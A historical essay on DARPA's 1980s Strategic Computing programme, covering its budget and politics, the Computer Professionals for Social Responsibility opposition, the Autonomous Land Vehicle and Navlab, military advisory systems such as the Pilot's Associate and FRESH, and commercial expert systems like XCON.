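The vehicle, the pilot's aid and the naval planner shared that $48 million, and the table does not divide it among them. Even if DARPA had given all of it to the vehicle, it would have spent less than a fifth of the programme's budget on building an agent. The same limit applies to the two advisory systems together. More than half the budget was for general technology that could be used in either agents or advisory systems.

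Some of that general technology suited one application more than the others. DARPA expected the vehicle to drive research on vision, the pilot's aid to drive speech recognition and the naval planner to drive work on natural language, while all three needed expert systems. Funding for vision research was therefore more likely to help the vehicle than the other two, but it could also help a tool such as a photo interpreter.

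The figures for 1984–1986 also understate how much DARPA eventually meant to spend on applications. The agency expected application costs to climb rapidly in the late 1980s and peak near the end of the programme. It estimated that the programme would need about $600 million in its first five years, but had not yet decided how to divide the roughly $305 million left for 1987 and 1988. These figures were plans, and later cuts to AI changed what DARPA spent.

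Even so, Kahn got more of what he wanted than the wording of the plan suggests. His May draft gave applications 19 per cent of spending in the first phase, and the October plan gave them 16 per cent over the first three years. The periods differ, so the comparison is rough, but there is no sign that Conway's rewriting increased the initial share for applications. It mostly changed how DARPA justified the rest of the spending.

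### Japan as a selling point

Congress was more worried about Japan than Cooper or Kahn was. In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan was about to take the lead in AI. Feigenbaum repeated the warning to a House committee and recommended DARPA as one of the bodies that could respond. He was not a disinterested witness, because Kahn's office had long funded him.

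Roland and Shiman write that the warning worked. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, complained to Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. Cooper was asking for $50 million for the first year, and Battista told him to spend substantially more.

Cooper and Kahn had been to Japan and thought the Japanese were far behind and taking the wrong approach. Cooper believed their main motive was machine translation between Japanese and other languages. He later admitted he had used Japan "unabashedly" as an argument in private talks with members of Congress, and had gone there to collect material for it. Reagan signed the law funding the programme on 8 December 1983.

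Members of Congress were afraid of losing the computer industry to Japan, as the country had lost ground in cars and consumer electronics. That fear helps explain why they funded Strategic Computing so readily, but it doesn't explain the mix of applications, because a good advisory system or a good robot would have reassured them equally well.

### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

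The most organised opposition came from computer scientists. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) traces Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) to a mailing list about nuclear war begun in 1981 at the Xerox centre where Conway worked. One of CPSR's founders, Severo Ornstein, had earlier helped build a computerised air defence system.

CPSR objected first to machines that could decide to kill. Its members expected the army's reconnaissance vehicle to turn into a robot tank, and asked who would write its rules of engagement and how it would recognise a child in its path. They had grounds for this, because DARPA's plan listed "weapons delivery" among the missions that autonomous land vehicles could support, and its introduction described a future in which autonomous vehicles carried out attacks. DARPA also acknowledged in the plan that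 commanders were worried about how such systems would behave as peace turned to war, when the rules of engagement could change quickly.

The group went further and argued that the applications drove the whole programme, so even a chip designer would be helping to build killing machines. That was a fair reading of the plan's logic, but most of the budget was for technology with many possible uses. Still, a researcher who took the money could not control which of those uses the military chose.

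CPSR also objected that Strategic Computing's software would probably contain errors, and that DARPA should therefore not develop it. Finn and DuPont describe discussions within the group, often led by the researcher Lucy Suchman, about whether to rely on such technical arguments or to say that the work was morally wrong. The choice mattered because better software would weaken only the technical argument.

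In its plan, DARPA described a radar that tracked aircraft automatically until an enemy sent in four planes together, which then split up in different directions. The radar aimed at the middle of the group and lost all four. Programmers at home needed several days to correct the problem. DARPA concluded that the military needed software that could adapt. A critic could just as well conclude that designers will always miss something, and that a machine acting alone will then quickly do the wrong thing.

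This argument applies more strongly to agents than to tools. If the naval planner gave bad advice, an officer could still reject it, though a tired staff with little time might not. The argument applied most strongly to the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles, which might leave no time to consult anyone. The initiative was separate from Strategic Computing, but many people confused the two, and DARPA encouraged the confusion by listing missile defence among the tasks that would need automated systems. When two senators pressed Cooper about how the president could make such a decision in time, he called the question hypothetical and lost his temper. CPSR's members decided that they did not want him in charge of Strategic Computing either.

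The Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984) was the closest thing to an official defence. DeLauer, the Pentagon's head of research, had commissioned it with money from Cooper's budget. It came out a year after Congress had approved the programme. The board's task force, chaired by the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, said DARPA was "absolutely right" to use three specific problems to drive the research. The task force did not answer CPSR directly. Its members disagreed about whether autonomous vehicles would be useful in combat, and left the question for other studies.

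Some of the task force's evidence supports the critics. The task force contrasted a laboratory demonstration, which had 100 rules and a day to respond, with a life-or-death system, which would need 10,000 rules and have to answer in one second. Two members, the computer scientist Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, head of the research company MITRE, doubted that AI was as ready as DARPA believed. Brooks thought the plan favoured "the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the doable".

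In a short note, *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility* (1984), John McCarthy of Stanford wrote that computer professionals had a duty to find ways for computers to improve society, such as databases that would expose people with fake medical and legal degrees. He suggested CPSR's name as if nobody were using it, probably as a dig at the group. The note offers CPSR a different agenda but does not answer its objections, since it never mentions weapons or Strategic Computing.

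CPSR's campaign did little to slow the programme, and Roland and Shiman report that it even raised the programme's standing in the Pentagon. Most computer scientists welcomed the funding, whatever they thought of the promises. At a conference in 1985, one of them said, "Strategic Computing is already a success. We've got the money."

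## 1984–1988: the Autonomous Land Vehicle

In August 1984 DARPA hired Martin Marietta, an aerospace company with a test site near Denver, to build the Autonomous Land Vehicle. The contract was worth $10.6 million over 42 months, with an option for two more years at $6 million. Martin had experience with remotely operated vehicles but was not a leader in AI research, so DARPA expected universities and other companies to supply most of the new ideas. The University of Maryland provided the early vision software.

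Clinton Kelly, who oversaw the project at DARPA, wanted a demanding timetable. He and Ronald Ohlander, who managed the agency's AI research, asked experienced vision researchers what they could achieve and by when. Roland and Shiman report that Kelly found the answers far too conservative and "sort of added twenty percent to them". After protests he accepted an easier schedule, but the researchers still thought it was too hard.

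### How the vehicle drove

The vehicle was a fibreglass box on eight wheels, 14 feet long and 10 feet high, with a diesel engine and racks of computers inside. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, later compared it to a Winnebago motorhome and said the vehicle's electronics needed dry ice.

Martin's engineers explained how it worked in a paper by Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues (1985), *The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) Preliminary Road-Following Demonstration*. For the first demonstration, the steps were these:

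1. A colour video camera took a picture of the road ahead.
2. Software combined the red, green and blue parts of the picture to make the road stand out, then turned it into a black-and-white image of road and not-road.
3. The software traced the edges of the road.
4. It calculated where those edges were in three dimensions and produced a "scene model", a list of points along the middle of the road with a confidence rating for each.
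5. A second program compared the scene model with the previous path. If the two disagreed too much, it threw the new model away. Otherwise it drew a smooth curve through the points for the vehicle to follow.
6. A third program compared the vehicle's position and heading with the curve 25 times a second, and adjusted the steering and speed.

The first four steps took 2.4 seconds, about 60 times too long for the vehicle to steer directly from the camera image. It therefore always followed a path calculated from an old picture.

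The time needed to process each picture limited the vehicle's speed. If the computer took T seconds per picture, the vehicle travelled for T seconds before the new path was ready, then followed that path for another T seconds while the computer worked on the next one. Each path therefore had to be at least as long as the speed multiplied by 2T. Martin's engineers wanted the vehicle to stay within 0.5 metres of the middle of the road. They estimated the steering error at 0.3 metres plus 2 centimetres for every metre of path, so a path could be no longer than 10 metres. At 5 km/h, or 1.4 metres a second, that left 10 ÷ (2 × 1.4), or about 3.6 seconds, to process each picture. At the 60 km/h that DARPA eventually wanted, it would have left 0.3 seconds.

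DARPA estimated that the finished vehicle's vision would need at least a 250-fold increase in computing power. Its high estimate was 100 billion instructions a second, about 3,000 times what computers managed in 1983. The first vehicle used a commercial image processor and several Intel circuit boards that were essentially personal computers. These were enough because the software only had to find the edges of a familiar road at about walking pace, without having to tell a bush from a boulder.

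### The demonstrations

In May 1985 the vehicle covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, or about 3.5 km/h. That was probably farther than Shakey ever travelled in total. DARPA allowed the vehicle to follow a stored map for up to a quarter of the distance if its vision failed, and Martin had surveyed the road to within 15 centimetres for this purpose. The vehicle drove 870 metres, or 86 per cent of the course, by vision.

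In the November 1985 test, DARPA no longer allowed the vehicle to steer by the map. It had to drive along a straight road at 10 km/h, take a sharp bend, stop at a junction, turn round and come back. Martin Marietta added a laser range finder, which swept a beam over the ground ahead and calculated distances from the reflections. The vehicle passed, though it often behaved erratically.

The table compares the schedule that Lowrie and colleagues gave in 1985 with the later results. Some of these results come from *Video Road-Following for the Autonomous Land Vehicle* (Turk, Morgenthaler and colleagues, 1987), another paper by Martin's engineers.

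| Date | Planned in 1985 | What the vehicle did |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | 1 km at 5 km/h | 1 km at an average of 3.5 km/h |
| November 1985 | 5 km at 10 km/h, with sharp corners | Completed the course with a sharp bend and a turn at a junction |
| 1986 | 20 km at 20 km/h, avoiding obstacles on the road | June: 4.5 km at up to 10 km/h. October: steered round obstacles, and separately reached 20 km/h on a clear road |
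| 1987 | 10 km across country at 5 km/h | Summer: drove across country. November: averaged 14 km/h on a road, with a top speed of 20 km/h |

At the formal demonstration in November 1987, the vehicle also steered round plastic dustbins at up to 8 km/h. The demonstration was much like the one planned for 1986. The vehicle kept passing its tests partly because they had become easier than those in the original schedule.

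Its most impressive drive took place outside these formal demonstrations, in the summer of 1987, when a team from Hughes, a company that DARPA paid to work on route planning, brought its own software to Denver. The computer chose a route from a digital map, and the vehicle followed it across open country, avoiding gullies, bushes, rocks and steep slopes. According to Roland and Shiman, no autonomous vehicle had previously driven itself across country on a route it had chosen. At the start of the project the vehicle had been an agent only in the sense that it could keep to a road, but now the software could work out how to reach a destination that a person gave it.

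### Building to a timetable

DARPA originally planned the first demonstration for November 1985. In late 1984 it added the May demonstration, perhaps to have something to show at Congress's budget hearings. Martin could not risk experimental equipment with so little time, so it bought most of the parts off the shelf. The image processor it chose was not particularly good, but it was available immediately and one of the Maryland researchers already knew how to use it.

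Meanwhile, the research meant to improve the vehicle had barely begun. Ohlander ran it as a separate vision programme with about a dozen contractors. Carnegie Mellon and the University of Rochester got their contracts in January 1985, but MIT didn't get its contract until August, three months after the first demonstration. General Electric, Honeywell and Columbia University signed well into 1986. Cooper had wanted the vehicle's needs to "pull" the research along, but Martin had to design the vehicle around what it could already buy.

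Lowrie and fellow engineers warned in 1985 that the programme would become "shortsighted" unless research concentrated on the long-range problems, but they also had another demonstration due in two months.

Roads were harder for the software to handle than expected. It could work one day and fail the next because the light had changed. Shadows, repair patches and dirt from heavy vehicles also caused errors, as did the low autumn sun glinting off pebbles in the tarmac.

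Even when the software found the edges of the road, it still had to calculate how far away they were. A single flat picture does not contain enough information for this, so the programmers had to assume something about the road's shape. They worked on four methods:

- "Vanishing point" assumed that the two edges of the road were parallel. A pothole at the side could make them appear to spread apart, and the computer would then conclude that the road folded back over the top of the vehicle.
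- "Flat earth" assumed that the road was level with the ground under the wheels. This was fast, but it gave wrong answers on hills and whenever the vehicle's body rocked.
- "Hill and dale" assumed that the road was always the same width. It worked better on slopes, but badly on banked curves and at junctions.
- "Zero bank" could handle curves but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

Roland and Shiman suggest that the schedule pushed Martin into narrow solutions like these. Another contractor's program for avoiding obstacles is good evidence for this, since it worked only on roads and could not even be tried in a car park. But I doubt that the schedule was the main cause in road-following. Carnegie Mellon's researchers had much more freedom, and as late as 1991 they too concluded that no single vision system could deal with every kind of road.

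The demonstrations more obviously harmed the vehicle's other purpose, which was to serve as a test bed for outside researchers. Martin made over 400 test runs in the two months before the June 1986 demonstration, 60 of them over the whole track. The engine wore out later that year. Martin's staff had little time to set up experiments that might not help with the next test, and the emphasis on speed led them to neglect work best done slowly, such as finding better ways to divide a picture into its parts.

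Even with a lighter schedule, visiting researchers would have faced technical obstacles. Martin's computers did not run Unix, the operating system most academics used, and the company had no connection to the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet. Researchers had to travel to Denver and adapt their programs there.

### Navlab

Ohlander had expected something like this, and he had what he called a "hankering" to see what a university could do for much less money. Carnegie Mellon already had a six-wheeled robot called Terregator, which it tested in a park near the campus. Its software sometimes misidentified tree trunks as roads, and the researchers had to mark the path edges with masking tape. Terregator was also too small to carry all the sensors they wanted, and its radio link was too slow to send the data to the laboratory.

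In May 1985, with Ohlander's support, the university proposed putting everything in a Chevrolet van. It offered two vans for less than $1.2 million and three more at $265,000 each, so that other laboratories could have their own. Kelly objected because the money might come out of the budget for Martin's vehicle. He eventually gave in, but budget cuts in 1986 left Carnegie Mellon with only one van.

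The van became Navlab, short for "navigation laboratory". Like Martin's vehicle, it had a video camera and a laser range finder. It also had room for what Chuck Thorpe, one of the project's leaders, called "onboard graduate students", who could find and fix faults on the spot. In early tests Navlab moved at 10 centimetres a second, about a tenth of the speed of Martin's vehicle at its first demonstration. DARPA's research managers liked having a vehicle that the press was not watching, because experiments could fail without embarrassing anyone.

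Navlab also helped Martin. From the summer of 1986, Carnegie Mellon sent the company software for planning paths and detecting obstacles, and Martin enrolled one of its employees in Thorpe's research group. Navlab was less successful at combining the work of all the vision contractors into one system, which DARPA had also asked it to do. Even with more time, the researchers still found that programs written elsewhere were hard to fit together and rarely worked outdoors, so they wrote their own.

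When Thorpe had a son in 1986, he joked that the boy and Navlab were in a 16-year contest to drive the Pennsylvania Turnpike first. A Good Science Project essay on DARPA's methods credits the student Dean Pomerleau with ending the contest early. In 1988 Pomerleau published a system that steered from camera images using a neural network, a program that learns from examples. He trained it on about 1,200 simulated road images, and by 1990 he was ready to take it on the turnpike. Strategic Computing's planners had paid little attention to neural networks, and a programme with fixed annual tests would probably have had trouble accommodating one.

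### The review and the cancellation

On 6 November 1987, the day after the last formal demonstration, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers met in Denver to review the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised Martin's efforts but called the programme "too much demo-driven". He complained that the company spent much of its time "shopping" for existing techniques to get it through the next test instead of using the new research.

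Kanade was not neutral, since Carnegie Mellon had a competing vehicle, but the criticism matched what Martin's own engineers had feared two years earlier. DARPA dropped the milestones and told Martin to maintain the vehicle as a test bed for other researchers.

Few researchers came to use the vehicle. Most preferred to collect pictures from its sensors and work on them at home. The first phase had cost more than $13 million, and with so few users it was hard to justify spending another $3 million to $4 million a year on the test bed, plus $2 million for related work.

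The army had never asked for the vehicle and did not want it. It still had no requirement for robotic combat vehicles. One officer complained that the vehicle was an easy target because it was big, slow and white. The officer had misunderstood the purpose of a research vehicle, but the army was supposed to be the eventual customer. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, days after Kelly left the agency, and Martin stopped work that winter.

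*ARPA and SCI*, an online review of Roland and Shiman's book, argues that they pay too much attention to managers and politics, and that autonomous robots failed in the 1980s because computers were too slow and nobody had good enough methods. This convincingly explains why the vehicle never came close to crossing open country at 60 km/h, but it explains the cancellation less well, since that came after the vehicle's best year. Navlab kept its funding despite the same technical limits, but it was cheaper and had researchers who wanted to use it. If the army had wanted Martin's vehicle as much, DARPA would have had a reason to keep paying for slow progress.

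Historians also disagree about whether the money was well spent. Roland and Shiman conclude that the vehicle stifled the new technology it was supposed to encourage. The Good Science Project is more generous, and suggests that the vehicle may have done more for the underlying research than DARPA's two advisory projects combined. It notes that DARPA's annual budget for image understanding rose from $2–3 million to $8–9 million when Strategic Computing began. The vehicle was the main reason to spend so much on vision, so it deserves some of the credit. But most of the lasting progress came from Navlab, which DARPA created largely because Martin's vehicle was too busy to be used for research.

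### Smart weapons and the army's return

DARPA had not turned against agents, despite the cancellation. In the summer of 1986 it had given contracts to seven teams, led by defence companies including Martin, General Dynamics and Lockheed, to develop "smart weapons". One project, the Autonomous Air Vehicle, would fly into enemy territory and launch bombs at a target. The other, the "intelligent munition", was a smart bomb. Both needed what DARPA called a "soupcan computer", which would take up less than 20 cubic inches and do 50 to 100 million calculations a second. DARPA had allowed about 1,300 times as much space for the land vehicle's computers.

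Roland and Shiman see the influence of James Tegnalia, DARPA's acting director in late 1985, who was far more interested in weapons than in computers. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility had warned that the reconnaissance vehicle would become a weapon, and DARPA was now openly funding autonomous weapons under the same programme.

Some of the land vehicle's technology was used in vehicles that left more of the driving to a person. In 1986 General Dynamics and another defence company, FMC, tested two remotely driven vehicles in Denver that used parts of the land vehicle's vision and reasoning software.

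Military interest in ground robots grew after 1990, when Congress put all of the Pentagon's robotics work under one office. The publicity that smart weapons and pilotless aircraft received in the Gulf War of 1991 increased it further. Erik Mettala, a DARPA programme manager, started Demo I, a project for remotely driven vehicles, and in 1992 Demo II, for autonomous ones. As the names suggest, DARPA still wanted public tests, but this time the army backed the work and paid part of the cost. Mettala's programme also paid for Carnegie Mellon's next vehicle, Navlab II, an army Humvee that used neural networks and reached 62 miles an hour on the highway.

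## 1984–1991: advisory systems for pilots, fleets and army staffs

While Martin Marietta was building the driverless vehicle, DARPA also paid for systems that would advise officers and leave most of the decisions to them. By 1987 the navy was using one at its Pacific headquarters and had taken another to sea. The air force's system for fighter pilots never went into service, and the army was still reviewing a prototype in 1994.

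### The Pilot's Associate

A fighter pilot has to fly the aircraft, watch its fuel and engines, keep track of the enemy and change the plan when something goes wrong. DARPA wanted the Pilot's Associate to take on some of this work, like an extra member of the crew. Early studies by the research company Perceptronics and others divided the job among five expert systems. Banks and Lizza (1991), in *Pilot's Associate*, group them as two assessors, two planners and an interface:

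- Situation assessment identified threats outside the aircraft.
- System status looked for faults in the aircraft itself.
- Mission planning prepared the flight and revised it on the way.
- Tactics suggested how to respond to a threat.
- The pilot interface took the pilot's requests and presented the advice.

The air force wanted this system and largely ran the project, with advice from AI researchers and experienced flight crews. Roland and Shiman quote an air force scientist who called the statement of work "almost philosophical" because it gave the contractors a goal without detailed specifications. The scientist admitted that this was risky but thought it had worked.

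In February 1986 DARPA chose two teams. Lockheed's team of eight companies and universities received $13.2 million to work on air-to-air combat, and McDonnell Aircraft's team of three companies received $8.8 million to work on attacks against ground targets. Lockheed and McDonnell each paid half the cost of their own project because they hoped the experience would help them win the contract for the air force's next fighter.

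As in DARPA's October 1983 plan, the pilot would stay in charge but could hand over some jobs in advance. In March 1988 Lockheed tested its system in a simulated cockpit. The system found and dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan, advised the pilot on how to evade an attack and released flares. Releasing flares is an action, so the Pilot's Associate was not purely a tool. *The Pilot's Associate*, an engineering paper on the project, also includes "aircraft control" in the work the system was supposed to help with. But the pilot still did the flying and could ignore the advice on evading the attack.

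According to the Good Science Project, the system took 180 minutes to do the calculations for 30 minutes of flight. DARPA had expected it to be slow at this stage and planned to move the software to faster computers from about 1990. The air force was pleased with the test and asked for a version that could fly within three years. A second demonstration, in November 1989, showed that the system could also reason from imperfect sensor data.

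The expert systems in the Pilot's Associate sometimes gave conflicting advice because each had its own objective. Lockheed's engineers developed a "plan and goal graph", which helped the software infer what the pilot was trying to do and advise accordingly. But the system could not reliably recognise some manoeuvres or predict where they would leave the aircraft involved. By about 1991 it was clear that the Pilot's Associate would not go into service.

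Banks, the air force's chief engineer on the project, and Lizza, its programme manager, wrote that the project "often needed nonexistent technology to implement the design". Engineers lacked good methods for reasoning with uncertain information and for modelling what a pilot wanted. They also had no good way to check that a large expert system was correct, which matters a great deal if a pilot has only seconds to act on its advice.

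Banks and Lizza presented these gaps as useful findings, since DARPA had wanted its applications to "pull" research along. As managers of the unfinished project, they had an obvious reason to see it that way, but their list plausibly explains why it was unfinished. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* describes the army's later Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a five-year helicopter programme based on the same idea. It cost $80 million, compared with $22 million for DARPA's two contracts.

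### FRESH at Pearl Harbor

The navy's largest planning project was at the headquarters of the Pacific Fleet in Hawaii. DARPA and the navy planned five expert systems there to monitor the fleet's readiness, compare its strength with the enemy's, simulate campaigns, write operations plans and help develop strategy. Work started with the readiness system, the Force Requirements Expert System (FRESH), which cost about $10 million.

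The developers tested FRESH in a room near the operational headquarters. The system received the same data as the headquarters but could not affect real ships. Navy officers and technicians tried each version, and the developers used their comments to improve the next. The navy set the requirements itself, so DARPA did not have to guess what the staff needed. The computers arrived in 1985 and the first prototype in June 1986.

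Nicholas Sherwood, a naval officer, observed the system in use for a master's thesis. Sherwood (1988), in *System Input/Output Changes Required to Export the Force Requirements Expert System (FRESH)*, includes practice cases from the navy's research centre in San Diego. One of them is about the cruiser *Worden*, which is about to leave Pearl Harbor for the Sea of Japan. Together with the thesis's description of the software, it shows what happened when a ship's readiness changed:

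1. The *Worden* reports that its air search radar has broken down, and lowers its readiness rating for air defence. It needs this radar for the voyage.
2. FRESH compares the new rating with a threshold set by the staff. The rating fails the test, so FRESH issues an alert.
3. An officer asks how long the repair will take and which other cruisers in Pearl Harbor have the same radar.
4. The officer sets the abilities that a replacement must have. FRESH ranks the available ships by how well they could do the job and explains its ranking. It also applies the navy's limits on time away from home, such as a maximum of six months for a deployment.
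5. The officer checks a likely candidate, the *Halsey*. Is its own radar working? How much fuel does it have? What is it scheduled to do next?
6. FRESH estimates the fuel and time that the *Halsey* would need to reach the area, and lists the duties it would miss.
7. The officer decides whether to send it.

Roland and Shiman report that by 1987 FRESH could do in 90 minutes what usually took the staff 15 hours. Sherwood's account of the Atlantic Fleet, which still did the same work by hand, is a useful check on this figure. When a ship broke down, the fleet's staff could look up the positions of other ships on a computer, but had to search through schedules and equipment records themselves or rely on memory. Finding a replacement could take several people a full working day or longer. The Atlantic staff therefore rarely asked "what if" questions, such as what they would do if a minor fault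 got worse, while officers at Pearl Harbor could put such questions to FRESH.

The 90-minute figure reflects what FRESH could do rather than its day-to-day operational use, which Sherwood called "very limited" in March 1988. Its main regular job was to produce the daily staff briefing's list of ships with poor readiness. Officers had to look up separately what was wrong with each ship. FRESH also made five-year schedules, but staff first had to prepare three-month schedules by hand, which could take weeks or months. It always put the smaller ships in a group on the carrier's timetable, although they needed maintenance at different times.

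The database had more serious faults. It contained duplicate and incorrect entries, and it gave every ship in a class the equipment list of the first ship built. The navy's parts centre thought that later ships shared at most half their equipment with the first, five years after work on a new class began. FRESH could therefore recommend a ship for a radar it didn't have. An officer who knew the ship might notice the error, and could in any case ask its crew before sending it anywhere.

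### The *Carl Vinson* and its secret data

The navy's other system went aboard the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* in early 1986. It was supposed to watch for threats to the carrier and its escorts, and recommend how to respond. One part would interview experienced officers and turn their answers into new rules. Fleet exercises in May convinced the navy that the system was useful. An improved version went aboard in August, and the ship took it on a six-month tour of the western Pacific, but the system still could not keep up with events in real time.

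The project grew out of ZOG, shipboard software that Allen Newell and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon had worked on in the 1970s. When a colleague asked Newell how much AI there was in ZOG, he answered "none". If the new system drew heavily on ZOG, as that history suggests, the navy may have been praising ordinary software as well as the expert systems.

Much of the information the system needed was secret. The Carnegie Mellon researchers did not have security clearances and did not want them, so they had to guess what the real data looked like and test the software on invented data. Twice a year they sent a new version to the navy's research centre in San Diego, where staff adjusted it and added information. Before sending it back, the navy removed everything classified, so the researchers could not see the secret information in their own system or how the system used it. The navy also sent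 people to Pittsburgh for long stays to explain as much as secrecy allowed.

This was a slow way to build an expert system, but it was workable because navy staff could correct the system's knowledge before officers relied on it. A vehicle that had to drive among real obstacles would have been much harder to develop from invented data.

### AirLand Battle Management

DARPA added AirLand Battle Management, a planning system for the army, to Strategic Computing after the program had begun. The army agreed in 1985 to share the cost, and DARPA chose the contractors in 1986. Separate expert systems would help the staffs of a corps (a formation of several divisions) and a division plan their troop movements, and another would plan the corps's artillery fire. The developers collected knowledge from officers at army bases and gave the army each prototype to test as soon as it was ready. One early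 program, which the research company MITRE wrote for an infantry division, got enthusiastic reviews.

The best-known figure for AirLand is DARPA's target of cutting the time a corps staff needed to prepare a battle plan from three days to two hours. In 1991, *AirLand Battle Management Program decision aids for battle management planning* (Wedlake and Hirschberg) still described a prototype meant to demonstrate that AI could "accelerate and improve" planning. Flanagan (1994) published an "early review" of one part of the prototype, by then described as an aid for divisions. In the same period the U.S. Army Research Institute had military experts assess the knowledge in another part, which worked out possible avenues of approach.

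The two-hour target is therefore weaker evidence than FRESH's 90 minutes, which came from a system in use at a headquarters. Eight years after choosing the contractors, the army was still checking whether AirLand's parts worked well enough. This was slow progress for a system that needed no computer vision and had a willing customer.

### DART and the claim that it repaid DARPA

The most celebrated of the advisory systems is DART, which American forces used to plan transport for the Gulf deployment of 1990–1991. Its reputation depends largely on the claim that it contributed enough to the war to justify all the spending on AI during Strategic Computing. Roland and Shiman write in their conclusion that DART "is said to" have done so, but they do not name a source or give a calculation there, so the claim is hearsay as it stands.

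DARPA's budgets indicate how large the benefit would have to be for the claim to be true. Strategic Computing's AI research received $19.8 million in 1986 and $22.9 million in 1987. If those years were typical, the programme would have spent about $200 million on AI research over ten years. The claim could also refer to all of DARPA's AI research over the same period. The agency's main computing office had $47 million for AI and robotics in 1987 and just under $31 million in 1989, which suggests a ten-year total between $300 million and $470 million.

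To support the claim, someone would have to estimate what the deployment would have cost with older planning methods, compare that with the actual cost, and decide how much of the saving came from AI rather than from faster computers or better records. They might also want to count benefits that are hard to price, such as troops arriving sooner. DART could easily have been worth building even if the claim is false, since it only had to repay its own cost.

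In *Computer technology* (2003), a review of Roland and Shiman's book in Issues in Science and Technology, John Alic points out that there are few measures for judging a programme with such varied aims. People may cite DART because a single striking success is easy to remember and repeat. Its success is good evidence that a planning tool could be useful in a crisis, but it is little help in judging whether DARPA had been right to fund tools over agents.

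### Comparing the advisory systems with the vehicle

The table compares the main projects. The times for catching a mistake are rough estimates, based on what each system was for.

| Project | Who wanted it | Early use | Time to catch a mistake | Main difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Land Vehicle | DARPA; the army had no requirement | Contractors' tests near Denver | Seconds | Seeing roads and obstacles | Cancelled in 1988 |
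| Pilot's Associate | Air force | Simulated cockpit, with advice from flight crews | Seconds | Interpreting manoeuvres quickly | Ended about 1991 |
| FRESH | Pacific Fleet | At headquarters from 1986 | Minutes or hours | Errors in the database | In use by 1987 |
| *Carl Vinson* system | Carnegie Mellon, then the navy | At sea from 1986 | Minutes | Speed and secret data | Navy found it useful |
| AirLand | Army, which shared the cost | Prototypes at army bases | Hours | Turning officers' knowledge into rules | Still a prototype in 1994 |

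The army's choices are the best evidence that user demand mattered. In the mid-1980s it had no interest in the driverless vehicle but agreed to pay for part of AirLand. Alic notes that the services have little tolerance for research unless they can foresee its use in a major weapons system. The army could easily see how it would use faster battle plans, whereas DARPA valued the vehicle mainly as a way to advance research on vision. The army may therefore have been choosing the more useful project, with no particular preference for tools, and a few years later it helped pay for autonomous vehicles.

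Early prototypes helped FRESH because officers could report faults while the developers were still working on it. But a prototype was also much easier to give to a headquarters than to a tank battalion. The staff could run FRESH alongside the old procedure and ignore it when it was wrong. Nobody could use a driverless vehicle that way, because it had to do the steering itself.

Planning also suited the technology of the 1980s better than driving did. DARPA's attempt to build a general-purpose expert system failed, but programs written for one job, such as FRESH, kept improving. These programs mostly used reports and records in which people had already described the world in words and numbers, while the vehicle had to work out its surroundings from camera images.

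The Pilot's Associate was mainly an advisory tool, and it never entered service, even though the air force wanted it and flight crews helped design it from early on. Like the Autonomous Land Vehicle, it had to interpret a fast-changing scene from imperfect sensors, and its user had almost no time to correct it. Carnegie Mellon's Navlab van was an autonomous agent, but it kept its funding even without a military customer. These exceptions to the contrast between successful tools and failed agents suggest that speed and sensing explain more of the results than autonomy does, although two cases are too few to settle it.

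DARPA did fund tools that depended on computer vision. ADRIES searched radar images for military targets, and SCORPIUS looked for submarines and bombers in photographs of bases. Comparing these tools with the vehicle would not separate the effect of autonomy from the effects of time pressure and the consequences of an error, because the tools worked on recorded images for intelligence analysts, who could look again at anything doubtful.

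A larger set of projects would help, but it would not fully solve the problem, because autonomy itself causes some of these differences. Without a person, the machine has to do all the seeing, and nobody is there to catch its mistakes. A comparison that held those things constant would leave out some of the main ways autonomy makes a system harder to build.

The most useful missing case is an agent that worked from written records, for a customer who wanted it, with hours to spare for corrections. FRESH came close. The Atlantic Fleet's staff, who hoped to get a copy, asked for a version that would automatically send each approved schedule change to the ships concerned. Sherwood estimated that this would take six person-months. An officer would still have had to approve each change, but removing that step would probably have needed little extra programming. The navy had good reason to keep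 the approval step because the database contained so many errors.

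## 1980–1993: expert systems sell, then funders retreat from AI

Both DARPA and private companies bought advisory systems in the 1980s. The companies bought expert systems, usually for one narrow job. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) gives as one reason that firms wanted a program to preserve the knowledge of skilled employees who were about to retire or lose their jobs. News of early successes also helped sales. In September 1983 the *CBS Evening News* reported that Prospector, the advisory program for geologists, had helped a company find molybdenum in Washington State. According to Roland and Shiman, firms were soon luring students out of graduate school with salaries of $30,000.

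### XCON

The best-known commercial expert system belonged to Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which assembled its VAX computers to order. Staff had to check that each order included every part the machine needed and work out where each part would go. DEC tried and failed to write an ordinary program for this, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon*, so it turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon. McDermott started work in December 1978 and delivered a first version in 1980. He called it R1, and it later became known as XCON.

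*R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes a program that decided whether an order for a VAX computer needed changes for the machine to work, and drew diagrams of how the parts fitted together. The program divided the job into steps and at each step applied the rules whose conditions matched the situation. Other expert systems often tried several answers before finding an acceptable one, but McDermott gave R1 enough knowledge of VAX computers to produce an acceptable answer on the first try.

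The University of Auckland offers an English version of one rule, to illustrate the "mind-numbing triviality" of the decisions. The rule helps to decide whether a disk drive can go into a cabinet. Its first two conditions are:

1. The program has reached the step of mounting optional parts in containers.
2. The computer is not a VAX-11/780, 11/782, 11/785, 8600 or 8650.

The first condition keeps the program from considering the rule at the wrong stage. The second limits the rule to the models for which it is correct.

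Like the navy's FRESH, XCON worked from written information (the order and DEC's manuals), and a technician had time to notice a bad diagram.

By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy. Middlesex University puts the savings at $25 million a year, while Roland and Shiman report that DEC estimated $40 million by the mid-1980s. If the orders came in evenly over six years, XCON saved about $1,900 to $3,000 an order, which is believable for machines this expensive.

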